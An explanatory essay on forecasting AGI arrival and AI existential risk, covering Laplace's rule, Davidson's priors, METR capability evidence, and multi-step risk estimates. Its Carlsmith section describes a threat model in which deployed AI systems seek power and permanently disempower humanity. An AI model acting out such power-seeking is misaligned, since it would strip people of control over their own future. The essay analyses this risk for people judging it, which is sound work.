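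The rule can be derived without calculus. Draw *p* at random between 0 and 1, then draw another random number for each year, and call the year a success if its number is below *p*. The first *n* years all fail only if *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this has probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, *n* + 1 failures in a row have probability 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next year also fails after *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of success is what remains:

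P(AGI next year, after *n* failed years) = 1/(*n* + 2)

P(AGI within the next *k* years, after *n* failed years) = *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1)

AI research became a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting 2026, the field has gone 70 years without AGI, so the chance of getting it in the ten years to 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

That estimate looks moderate, but the same rule would have given far too high a probability in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) within ten years. The partition problem also recurs, because making each trial a month instead of a year raises the chance for the first year from 50% to 92% (12/13). After 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters (months give 12.5% by 2036), because the failures outweigh the starting assumption.

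### Davidson's first-trial probability

Tom Davidson tackled these problems in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Laplace's forecaster knows nothing about the universe except the record of successes and failures, whereas people in 1956 knew that very ambitious projects rarely succeed within a decade. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose *f*, the probability of success on the first trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial becomes

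1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

With *f* = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. With *f* = 1/300 it is equivalent to applying Laplace's rule as if there had been 298 failed years before 1956. The chance of AGI within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1/*f* − 1), so the chance by 2036 is now 10/(70 + 10 + 299) = 10/379, or about 2.6%.

The 12% and 2.6% forecasts both take into account the same 70 years of failure. Those years cut the Laplacian's chance for the next year from 1/2 to 1/72, but they cut the other forecaster's only from 1/300 to 1/370, because she never expected quick success. The forecasts still differ only because the two forecasters started with different beliefs. Seventy years of failure is strong evidence that AGI isn't easy but weak evidence about how hard it is beyond that, so it doesn't support the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long.

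The start date matters in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster thinks that serious attempts began only after 2012, when neural networks started to win image recognition contests. She counts 14 failures instead of 70. Under Laplace's rule, her chance for 2036 rises from 12% to 40%, but with *f* = 1/300 it rises only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose *f* by looking at past cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to develop. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and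 people landed on the moon in 1969. Davidson admits that he picked successes. He concluded from this class that AGI should have between a 5% and a 50% chance of being built in the first 50 years of the attempt. His formula turns those limits into an *f* of roughly 1/1,000 to 1/50.

A less encouraging class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counted two clear cases in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which gives a rate of one in 5,000 per year. Because technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times, he assumed that a year with twice as much technological progress is twice as likely to bring a transformation. This raised the annual chance in 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40, which is 40 to 125 times the raw rate. He capped *f* at 1/100 because AGI is only one possible transformation. A reader who rejects the assumption about progress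 would set a far lower cap.

Davidson gave little weight to the other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards. They set another upper limit, because a forecaster who gave all of them a high chance would be predicting more breakthroughs than recent decades produced. He gave the least weight to famous mathematical conjectures, which resemble AGI only if AGI depends on one deep insight. Data on how long conjectures stay open suggested a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. He settled on a range for *f* of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single estimate.

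He also questioned whether a year is the right unit for a trial. If the number of people working on AI grows, later years should count for more. Research fields typically grow by 4% a year, so he counted one trial for every 4% increase in AI researchers. Their number was growing by about 11% a year, which makes almost three trials per year. He also tried counting a trial for every 20% increase in the computation used to build the largest systems, roughly assuming that 1% more researchers help as much as 5% more computation. Under another approach based on computation, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the time one system had used as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years or, in a more demanding version, as much as evolution needed to produce the brain.

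These are the results that Open Philanthropy published in 2021, when *n* was 64.

| AGI by | Trials counted in | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 2036 | Researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| 2036 | All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2100 | All combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined figures include some weight on AGI being impossible (10% in the central estimate), and Davidson set all the weights by intuition. One objection is that AGI may need several discoveries in sequence, so the odds of success wouldn't be the same every year. Davidson tested models of that kind, and after a few decades their chance of success on the next trial was within a factor of two of his own model's. The results are similar because the sequential models include no information on how many discoveries remain, so only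 one might be left.

Davidson deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation when AI research began and have since received only a yearly update giving the number of researchers, the amount of computation and the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the omitted information suggests the figures are too low.

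### The evidence of late 2026

Much of that information comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve passes through 50%. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

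The growth rate of AI time horizons is known more reliably than any single horizon. METR had treated the times tasks take people as exact, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

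METR found more striking evidence in an 11-week study inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

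The assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected such an AI in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35–65% probability to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a stricter standard than AGI, so AGI by 2036 should get at least as high a probability. Davidson also changed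 his mind, writing in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

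### How far the evidence moves a prior

To use this evidence in Bayes' rule, a reader needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI is coming by 2036 divided by its probability if AGI isn't coming by then. Suppose three readers all put the first probability at 60%. One thinks machines could easily have become this good at software without being close to AGI, so she puts the second at 20%, for a ratio of 3. Another puts it at 6%, for a ratio of 10. The third finds it hard to imagine this much progress unless AGI is close, and puts it at 2%, for a ratio of 30. The table applies their ratios to the two priors above and to a much more sceptical one.

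| Prior for AGI by 2036 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 2.6% (*f* = 1/300) | 7.5% | 21% | 45% |
| 12% (Laplace) | 30% | 58% | 81% |

These ratios are invented, but the table shows how much reasonable people can disagree. Someone who starts at 2.6% and considers the evidence only mildly informative should still nearly triple her estimate. She would need a ratio of 37 to reach even odds.

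The ratio should cover all the evidence together. METR's time horizons, the assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI's data all partly reflect the same improvement in the same kind of model, so they aren't independent even once we know whether AGI is coming by 2036. Assigning each a ratio of 3 and multiplying them to get 27 would therefore be wrong. The AI Futures forecast should get no ratio of its own, or only a small one, since Lifland and colleagues name the METR assessment as their single biggest source.

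Their forecast also shows how strong evidence has to be to support a very near date. With *f* = 1/300, the prior for AGI in 2027 alone is 1/370. Raising that to 35–65% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to 700. Evidence can be that strong. Someone who sees a house with its walls up and its roof half finished doesn't need statistics on how long houses take to build. But this requires a fairly clear view of how much work remains, and AI Futures' own model gives some reason for doubt. Even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one AI Futures inferred from METR's report. A result that surprising is a reason both to expect AGI sooner and to trust the model less. AI Futures also added several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but these assume that a recent trend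 will continue, which is the point in dispute.

### Why people read the same evidence differently

People who doubt that AGI is close usually dispute the conclusions drawn from METR's measurements rather than the measurements themselves, and METR agrees with several of their points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but horizon lengths varied widely between fields, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

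The gap is largest where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A sceptic can point out that the models still fail at the work that would matter most for automating research. An optimist can reply that METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

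People also disagree about reliability. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, stresses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's famous chart is about succeeding half the time. Companies' own records suggest that this matters a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents do on work that its researchers assign. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such records with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% reliability, he found that the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's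 records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He converted the implied horizons from another index rather than using METR's measurements, and neither company's records cover Anthropic's models. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for those caveats to explain easily, and it supports a lower likelihood ratio. The ratio should stay above 1, because agents that finish nearly half of such research tasks are still much more probable if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't.

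There may be no fact that settles how big the recent jump in AI capability was. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so "exponential" describes the measure, not necessarily the capability. This undercuts confident claims of a slowdown as much as those of an explosion. It matters much less to a forecaster who asks which tasks AI can do this year that it couldn't do last year.

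Evidence also moves people less if they expected it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March a new model reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours on a different set of tasks, which is close to her original figure. Someone who had held the January forecast all year had little reason to change their mind about AGI because of the time horizons, though METR's findings at Anthropic could still have surprised them.

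### Whether this is an ordinary decade

Some sceptics start far below 2.6%. They argue that AGI could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any single decade is well under 1%, and only strong evidence should change that. This argument also relies on the principle of indifference, so its result depends on which possibilities are listed. Spreading probability evenly gives 0.1% per decade only if the list covers 1,000 decades, or 10,000 years. A sceptic can use fewer decades by giving most of her probability to "never", but then she needs an argument for "never", and the arguments that AGI is impossible are weak. In Davidson's terms, 0.1% for the next decade corresponds to an *f* of about 1/10,000. Someone with that prior in 1956 would have given the new field a 0.5% chance of success in its first 50 years. That is a possible view of a very hard problem, but it is a strong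 claim about AGI rather than a neutral starting point.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to treating decades as interchangeable. He was writing about superintelligence, but his point applies to AGI too. Such a technology is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade that follows extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. It is unlikely to arrive without such signs, or centuries after them.

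Suppose, for example, that a sceptic gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next 100 decades, an average of 0.5% per decade. She expects ten of those decades to follow extraordinary progress, and thinks that if AGI arrives, there is an 80% chance it will arrive in one of those ten. The ten then share 40 percentage points, or 4% each, while each of the other 90 gets about 0.1%. If she agrees that the coming decade is one of the ten, her estimate for it rises eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%. This is the same kind of update as in the table above, so she can't also apply the full ratio for METR's results without counting rapid progress twice.

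A good reply is that early progress has misled people before. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose computing machine, and it must have seemed that the field was advancing quickly, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. The number of steps a field has taken is also a poor guide to how many remain. Chappell can accept both points, because he is defending a chance of more than 1%, which is compatible with a 99% chance that the field soon stalls.

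The disagreement then comes down to whether current methods lead to AGI at all. Many sceptics think they don't, because today's systems learn inefficiently and can't identify and acquire the abilities they lack. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2036 a 40% chance if current methods lead there, and 0.1% if they don't. If she is 90% sure that they don't, her overall estimate is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90, or about 4%. For her estimate to be below 1%, she has to be almost 98% sure that they don't.

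That much certainty has become harder to justify. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, AI already speeds up the research that would look for a replacement for current methods. Even if those methods reached a dead end, the search for better ones could then go faster than it used to, so the 0.1% is probably too low as well.

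## Estimating a risk by multiplying the steps that lead to it

Davidson could begin with how long other ambitious technologies took. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, so people who want a number often list the steps that would have to happen, estimate each one and multiply. They are using the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Each figure after the first is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, which can differ a lot from its chance on its own. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the disputes are about which steps to list and what numbers to give them.

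### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by permanently taking power from humanity. He considered what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as research or strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans.

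| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
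| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He gave the fourth step a higher probability because it assumes the third: if dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and look attractive, someone careless will probably deploy one. For the fifth step, he considered how far $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is from the loss of everything, and how strongly people would react to that damage.

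He was unsure of these numbers, and when he tried low and high figures for every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six figures in the report unchanged. Raising each of the first five figures by only about a seventh (65% to 74%, 40% to 46% and so on) doubles the product to 10%.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

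The same method gave a far lower probability for a different question in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The paper estimated the chance that by 2043 companies will have widely deployed AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. This is a much higher bar than AGI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions.

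The last column below is an invented reader's attempt to bring their figures up to date.

| Step by 2043, given the earlier steps | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | A reader in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 80% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 73% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 60% |
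| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 90% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% | 70% |
| AI systems don't cause or advise a delay | 90% | 90% |
| War doesn't delay it too long | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 11% |

The software steps look much more likely to succeed than they did in 2023. The 60% estimate for algorithms reflected slow progress in walking robots, driverless cars and radiology, and the unreliability of chatbots. The growth in METR's time horizons is the main reason to raise that estimate, but models are still unreliable, and a stricter reader might go no higher than 75%.

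The 40% estimate for the learning step came from the observation that people acquire most skills through repeated attempts over 20 or 30 years. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human can. But a hundred copies can each bake one and pool the results, and models reached a professional standard on many software tasks without decades of practice. The concern about slow, sequential practice is still partly valid for physical work.

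The cost step matters most, since certainty about both software steps would raise the total only to 1.7%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that this much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. They expected better chips to cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. To satisfy the cost step, an AGI would therefore have to use about a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They had little idea how much it would need, so they spread their credence evenly over ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to a hundred thousand brains, and arrived at 16% for this step.

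Companies now sell agents that do hours of skilled work for far less than $250,000 an hour, which is evidence for the lower bands. If the reader splits her credence between the two lowest bands, the same calculation gives 73%. She should then also raise her probability for the step about chips and electricity, because a cheaper AGI needs less of both. The 2023 essay puts that step at 86% to 98% when the needs are small.

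The reader left the political steps unchanged. If the risk of war were spread evenly up to 2043, three and a half years without war would raise the chance of avoiding it only from 70% to about 75%. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all *intellectual* work, it needs no robots. Setting the robot step to 100%, as the essay suggests for doubters, would make her total 18%.

Her figures are debatable, but they show how quickly a product of ten numbers can change. The table below gives the product when every step has the same probability.

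| Each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

### How multiplying goes wrong

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave each one 50%. Trump won the nomination, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the case as a warning, because a candidate who has survived five stages has a better than even chance of surviving the sixth. If Silver had used rising chances, say 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product would have been 13%.

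The error can be large even when every figure is right on its own. Suppose a risk requires six steps, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that every step has a 90% chance or that every step has a 30% chance. Her chance for any single step is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ (53%) and 0.3⁶ (0.07%), or about 27%. Each step that happens is evidence for the higher chance, so her figure should be 75% for the second step if the first has happened, and 84% for the third if the first two have.

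Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did try to allow for this. They assumed that factories would be built much faster in a world close to transformative AGI, and that war and regulation would be *more* likely there, since a country about to lose its exports and its military standing might attack. They also argued that early AI would do little to speed up its own development, just as steam engines and computers had not caused growth to accelerate suddenly. That assumption affects several of the steps at once, and METR's evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic counts against it.

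Multiplying the steps also leaves out any route to the outcome that skips one. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition might seek power. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he didn't think such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

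A related mistake is to treat factors that can compensate for each other as separate requirements. Suppose a project succeeds if five scores add up to more than their expected total, and each score is as likely to be above average as below. Requiring all five to be above average gives a chance of 1 in 32, but the real chance is one half, since a good score can make up for a bad one. The 2023 essay avoids this mistake within the cost step, where better algorithms can make up for expensive chips. Critics thought the essay still required too many separate successes elsewhere.

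People are also reluctant to state very high probabilities. Saying 90% when the right figure is 99% makes little difference for one step, but over ten steps it lowers the combined probability from about 90% to about 35%. A longer list of steps will then usually give a lower answer, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for low estimates that people reach in these ways.

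### When the low answer is right

People can use the name to dismiss any low estimate. As Carlsmith argues in his own defence, some outcomes do need many things to happen, and a person who guesses the total directly may overlook that. A forecaster in the discussion of his draft added that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a clash leading to war, and that going through the steps usually lowers their estimates. However, the forecaster had never used more than about four steps.

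Another participant objected that an estimate of 5% means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident, but conceded that an unlikely combination of events can justify that much confidence. For example, nobody should expect to draw a magenta ball from an urn that holds balls of seventeen colours.

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, gives two possible explanations for a low product in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. Carlsmith's method may be biased, or the outcome may really need several separate things to go wrong. For example, an AI system could cause a great disaster without causing extinction. Sempere felt that people around him wanted him to simply accept the first explanation, but he suggests dividing one's credence between the two and leans towards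 the second.

Suppose a reader is 60% sure that Carlsmith's steps, which give a risk of 5%, are about right, and would put the risk at 20% if they are badly biased. Her estimate is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 11%. This calculation uses Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is flawed. Sempere took the risk seriously, putting it at about 10%, and was arguing against people who put it at 80% or more.

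### Averaging when the steps are uncertain

So far each step has had a single number, but people are often unsure of those numbers by a factor of ten or more. In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply them, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study how many alien civilisations there might be.

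About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. Most of the products are low because a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding an answer of 100% doesn't raise the product. Bates summarised the products by their geometric mean, 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean of two numbers is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The two means can be very far apart. If someone has equal credence in a true risk of 20% and one of 0.02%, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 0.6%.

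- Arithmetic mean: (20% + 0.02%) / 2 = 10%
- Geometric mean: √(0.20 × 0.0002) = 0.6%

(Bates averaged odds rather than probabilities, which would give 0.7% here.)

Someone deciding whether to act needs the arithmetic mean, 10%. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 airliners that look identical. Half have a hidden fault and a 20% chance of crashing on their next flight, and the rest have a 0.02% chance. About 100 will crash, so a passenger who can't tell the planes apart has a 10% chance of being on one that does. If she used the geometric mean, about 0.6%, she would expect about six crashes. She might then refuse a safety measure that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, even though there is a 50% chance that her risk is 20%.

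When a computer picks the answer for each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products tends towards the product of the steps' arithmetic means, so the simulation couldn't have lowered that mean. The arithmetic mean of Bates's products was close to 15%. The fall to 1.6% came from summarizing the products in a different way, and the 1.6% shouldn't replace the 15% in a decision about how much to spend on prevention.

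People who prefer geometric means reply that survey answers aren't possible true risks in the way that the two kinds of airliner are. They are opinions, some of them careless, and a few very high ones can greatly raise an arithmetic mean. If one person in twenty says 50% and the rest say one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 2.5%, and it would hardly change if the rest said one in a billion. This is a reasonable argument about how to combine people's opinions. But the geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1%, and of 100% to 99%, before calculating it. And once a reader has decided how much credence to give each possible risk, she has to use the arithmetic mean to follow the rules of probability.

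More usefully, Bates pointed out that the spread matters as well as the average. If the risk is either 20% or 0.02%, research that shows which could be very valuable, because the two call for such different responses. In the survey, the answers that best separated low-risk from high-risk cases included those on whether an AI system that had started to seek power could go on to overpower humanity, so Bates recommended more work on that question. However, the simulation combines one person's answer on the third step with another's on the fourth, so it loses any tendency for the same people to give consistently low or high answers.

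### Checks on a multi-step estimate

A reader can test an estimate of this kind, her own or someone else's, in a few minutes.

- Write down an overall probability before looking at the steps. Someone who would have said 20% needs an average of about 85% per step to get there with ten steps. If her product is far lower, she should find the step that changed her mind. If no single step did, the length of the list may be responsible.
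- Before giving a number for a step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have happened. At Carlsmith's fifth step, AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, and whatever people did to prevent it has failed.
- Merge some steps and multiply again. Carlsmith tried a three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, and got 4.6%, close to his original answer. He admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then, so it is better to ask someone who hasn't seen the longer list.
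- Break down the opposite outcome too. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe takes five things, such as developers noticing the danger and governments cooperating, and that each gets 70%. The chance of avoiding it is then 17%, which can't be right if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. One of the two lists must have wrong numbers, or steps that aren't really necessary.
- Add a line for "some other way", and give it a number even if no example comes to mind.
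- Try the list on a question that should have a higher answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reran theirs for 2100 and got 41%, so their method doesn't force every answer towards zero. Most of the difference came from the extra 57 years, which means that anyone who disputes their 0.4% should look hardest at the steps they thought would take too long.

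## Why a near-zero probability needs justification

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived their 0.4% from ten figures that anyone can inspect and dispute. Other people give far lower probabilities without explaining how they got there. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, published an online calculator for estimating how much AI risk should worry its users. It offered options from 90% down to 0.01% for the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century, and some people objected that the lowest option was too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Scott Alexander replied in *On Overconfidence* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that hardly anyone is justified in giving a number like that.

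A credence of exactly zero is a different mistake from a very small one, and it is easier to diagnose.

### Zero

No evidence can raise a credence of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one two-headed coin, picks one, and tosses it repeatedly. An onlooker who thinks he picked at random starts with a one in three credence that the coin is two-headed. Her credence rises to 80% after three heads in a row and 99.8% after ten. Her friend was certain from the start that the coin was fair, so the friend's credence that it is two-headed would still be zero after a thousand heads.

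The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, perhaps one in a million, so that astronauts who brought back samples of cheese could change his mind. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* adds that moving from an ordinary starting probability to zero would take infinitely strong evidence, which nobody can have. So a person who assigns AGI a probability of zero can't have reached that number by studying AI. If AGI then arrives, the logarithmic scoring rule also gives her an infinite penalty.

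Philosophers disagree about whether the rule holds without exception. They call the strict version regularity. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) defines it as the principle that a rational person gives credence 0 only to what is ruled out by things she is already certain of. One argument for regularity is that someone with credence 0 in an event should be willing to take a bet that loses her money if the event happens and wins her nothing if it doesn't, which looks foolish if the event could happen at all.

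*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* sets out the standard counterexample to regularity, a dart that must land at one of infinitely many equally likely points. If each point had the same positive probability, however small, enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each must have probability 0, even though the dart will land on one of them. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by allowing infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a coin tossed forever. Let *p* be the chance that it always lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has a chance of one half, and then all the later ones must too. But the later tosses are also an endless series, so their chance of all landing heads should also be *p*. Hence *p* = *p*/2, and the only solution is 0.

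In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Alan Hájek rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. Easwaran also rejects it, but the dispute continues. Thong (2023) offers a counterexample to their way of ranking a possible event of probability 0 above an impossible one.

None of this helps someone who assigns AGI a probability of zero. The counterexamples need infinitely many possibilities, but there are only two here, since AGI either arrives by a given date or doesn't. Easwaran does allow someone to raise a probability from zero, but only after learning something to which she had also assigned zero, such as the exact point where a dart landed. She wouldn't have assigned zero to a new test result for an AI system.

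Cromwell's rule is also much weaker than people tend to assume. A credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ satisfies the rule because it is above zero. We can't strictly rule out an AI catastrophe, but we can't strictly rule out that the moon is made of green cheese either, so being unable to rule something out is no reason by itself to worry about it.

### What one in a million commits a person to

The table shows where people with different starting credences should end up after seeing the same evidence.

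| Starting credence | Evidence 10 times likelier if the claim is true | 1,000 times likelier | 1,000,000 times likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |

If someone starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that AGI is coming, even extraordinary evidence, a thousand times more likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't, should leave her 99.9% sure that it isn't. To get from one in a million to even odds, she would need about twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't.

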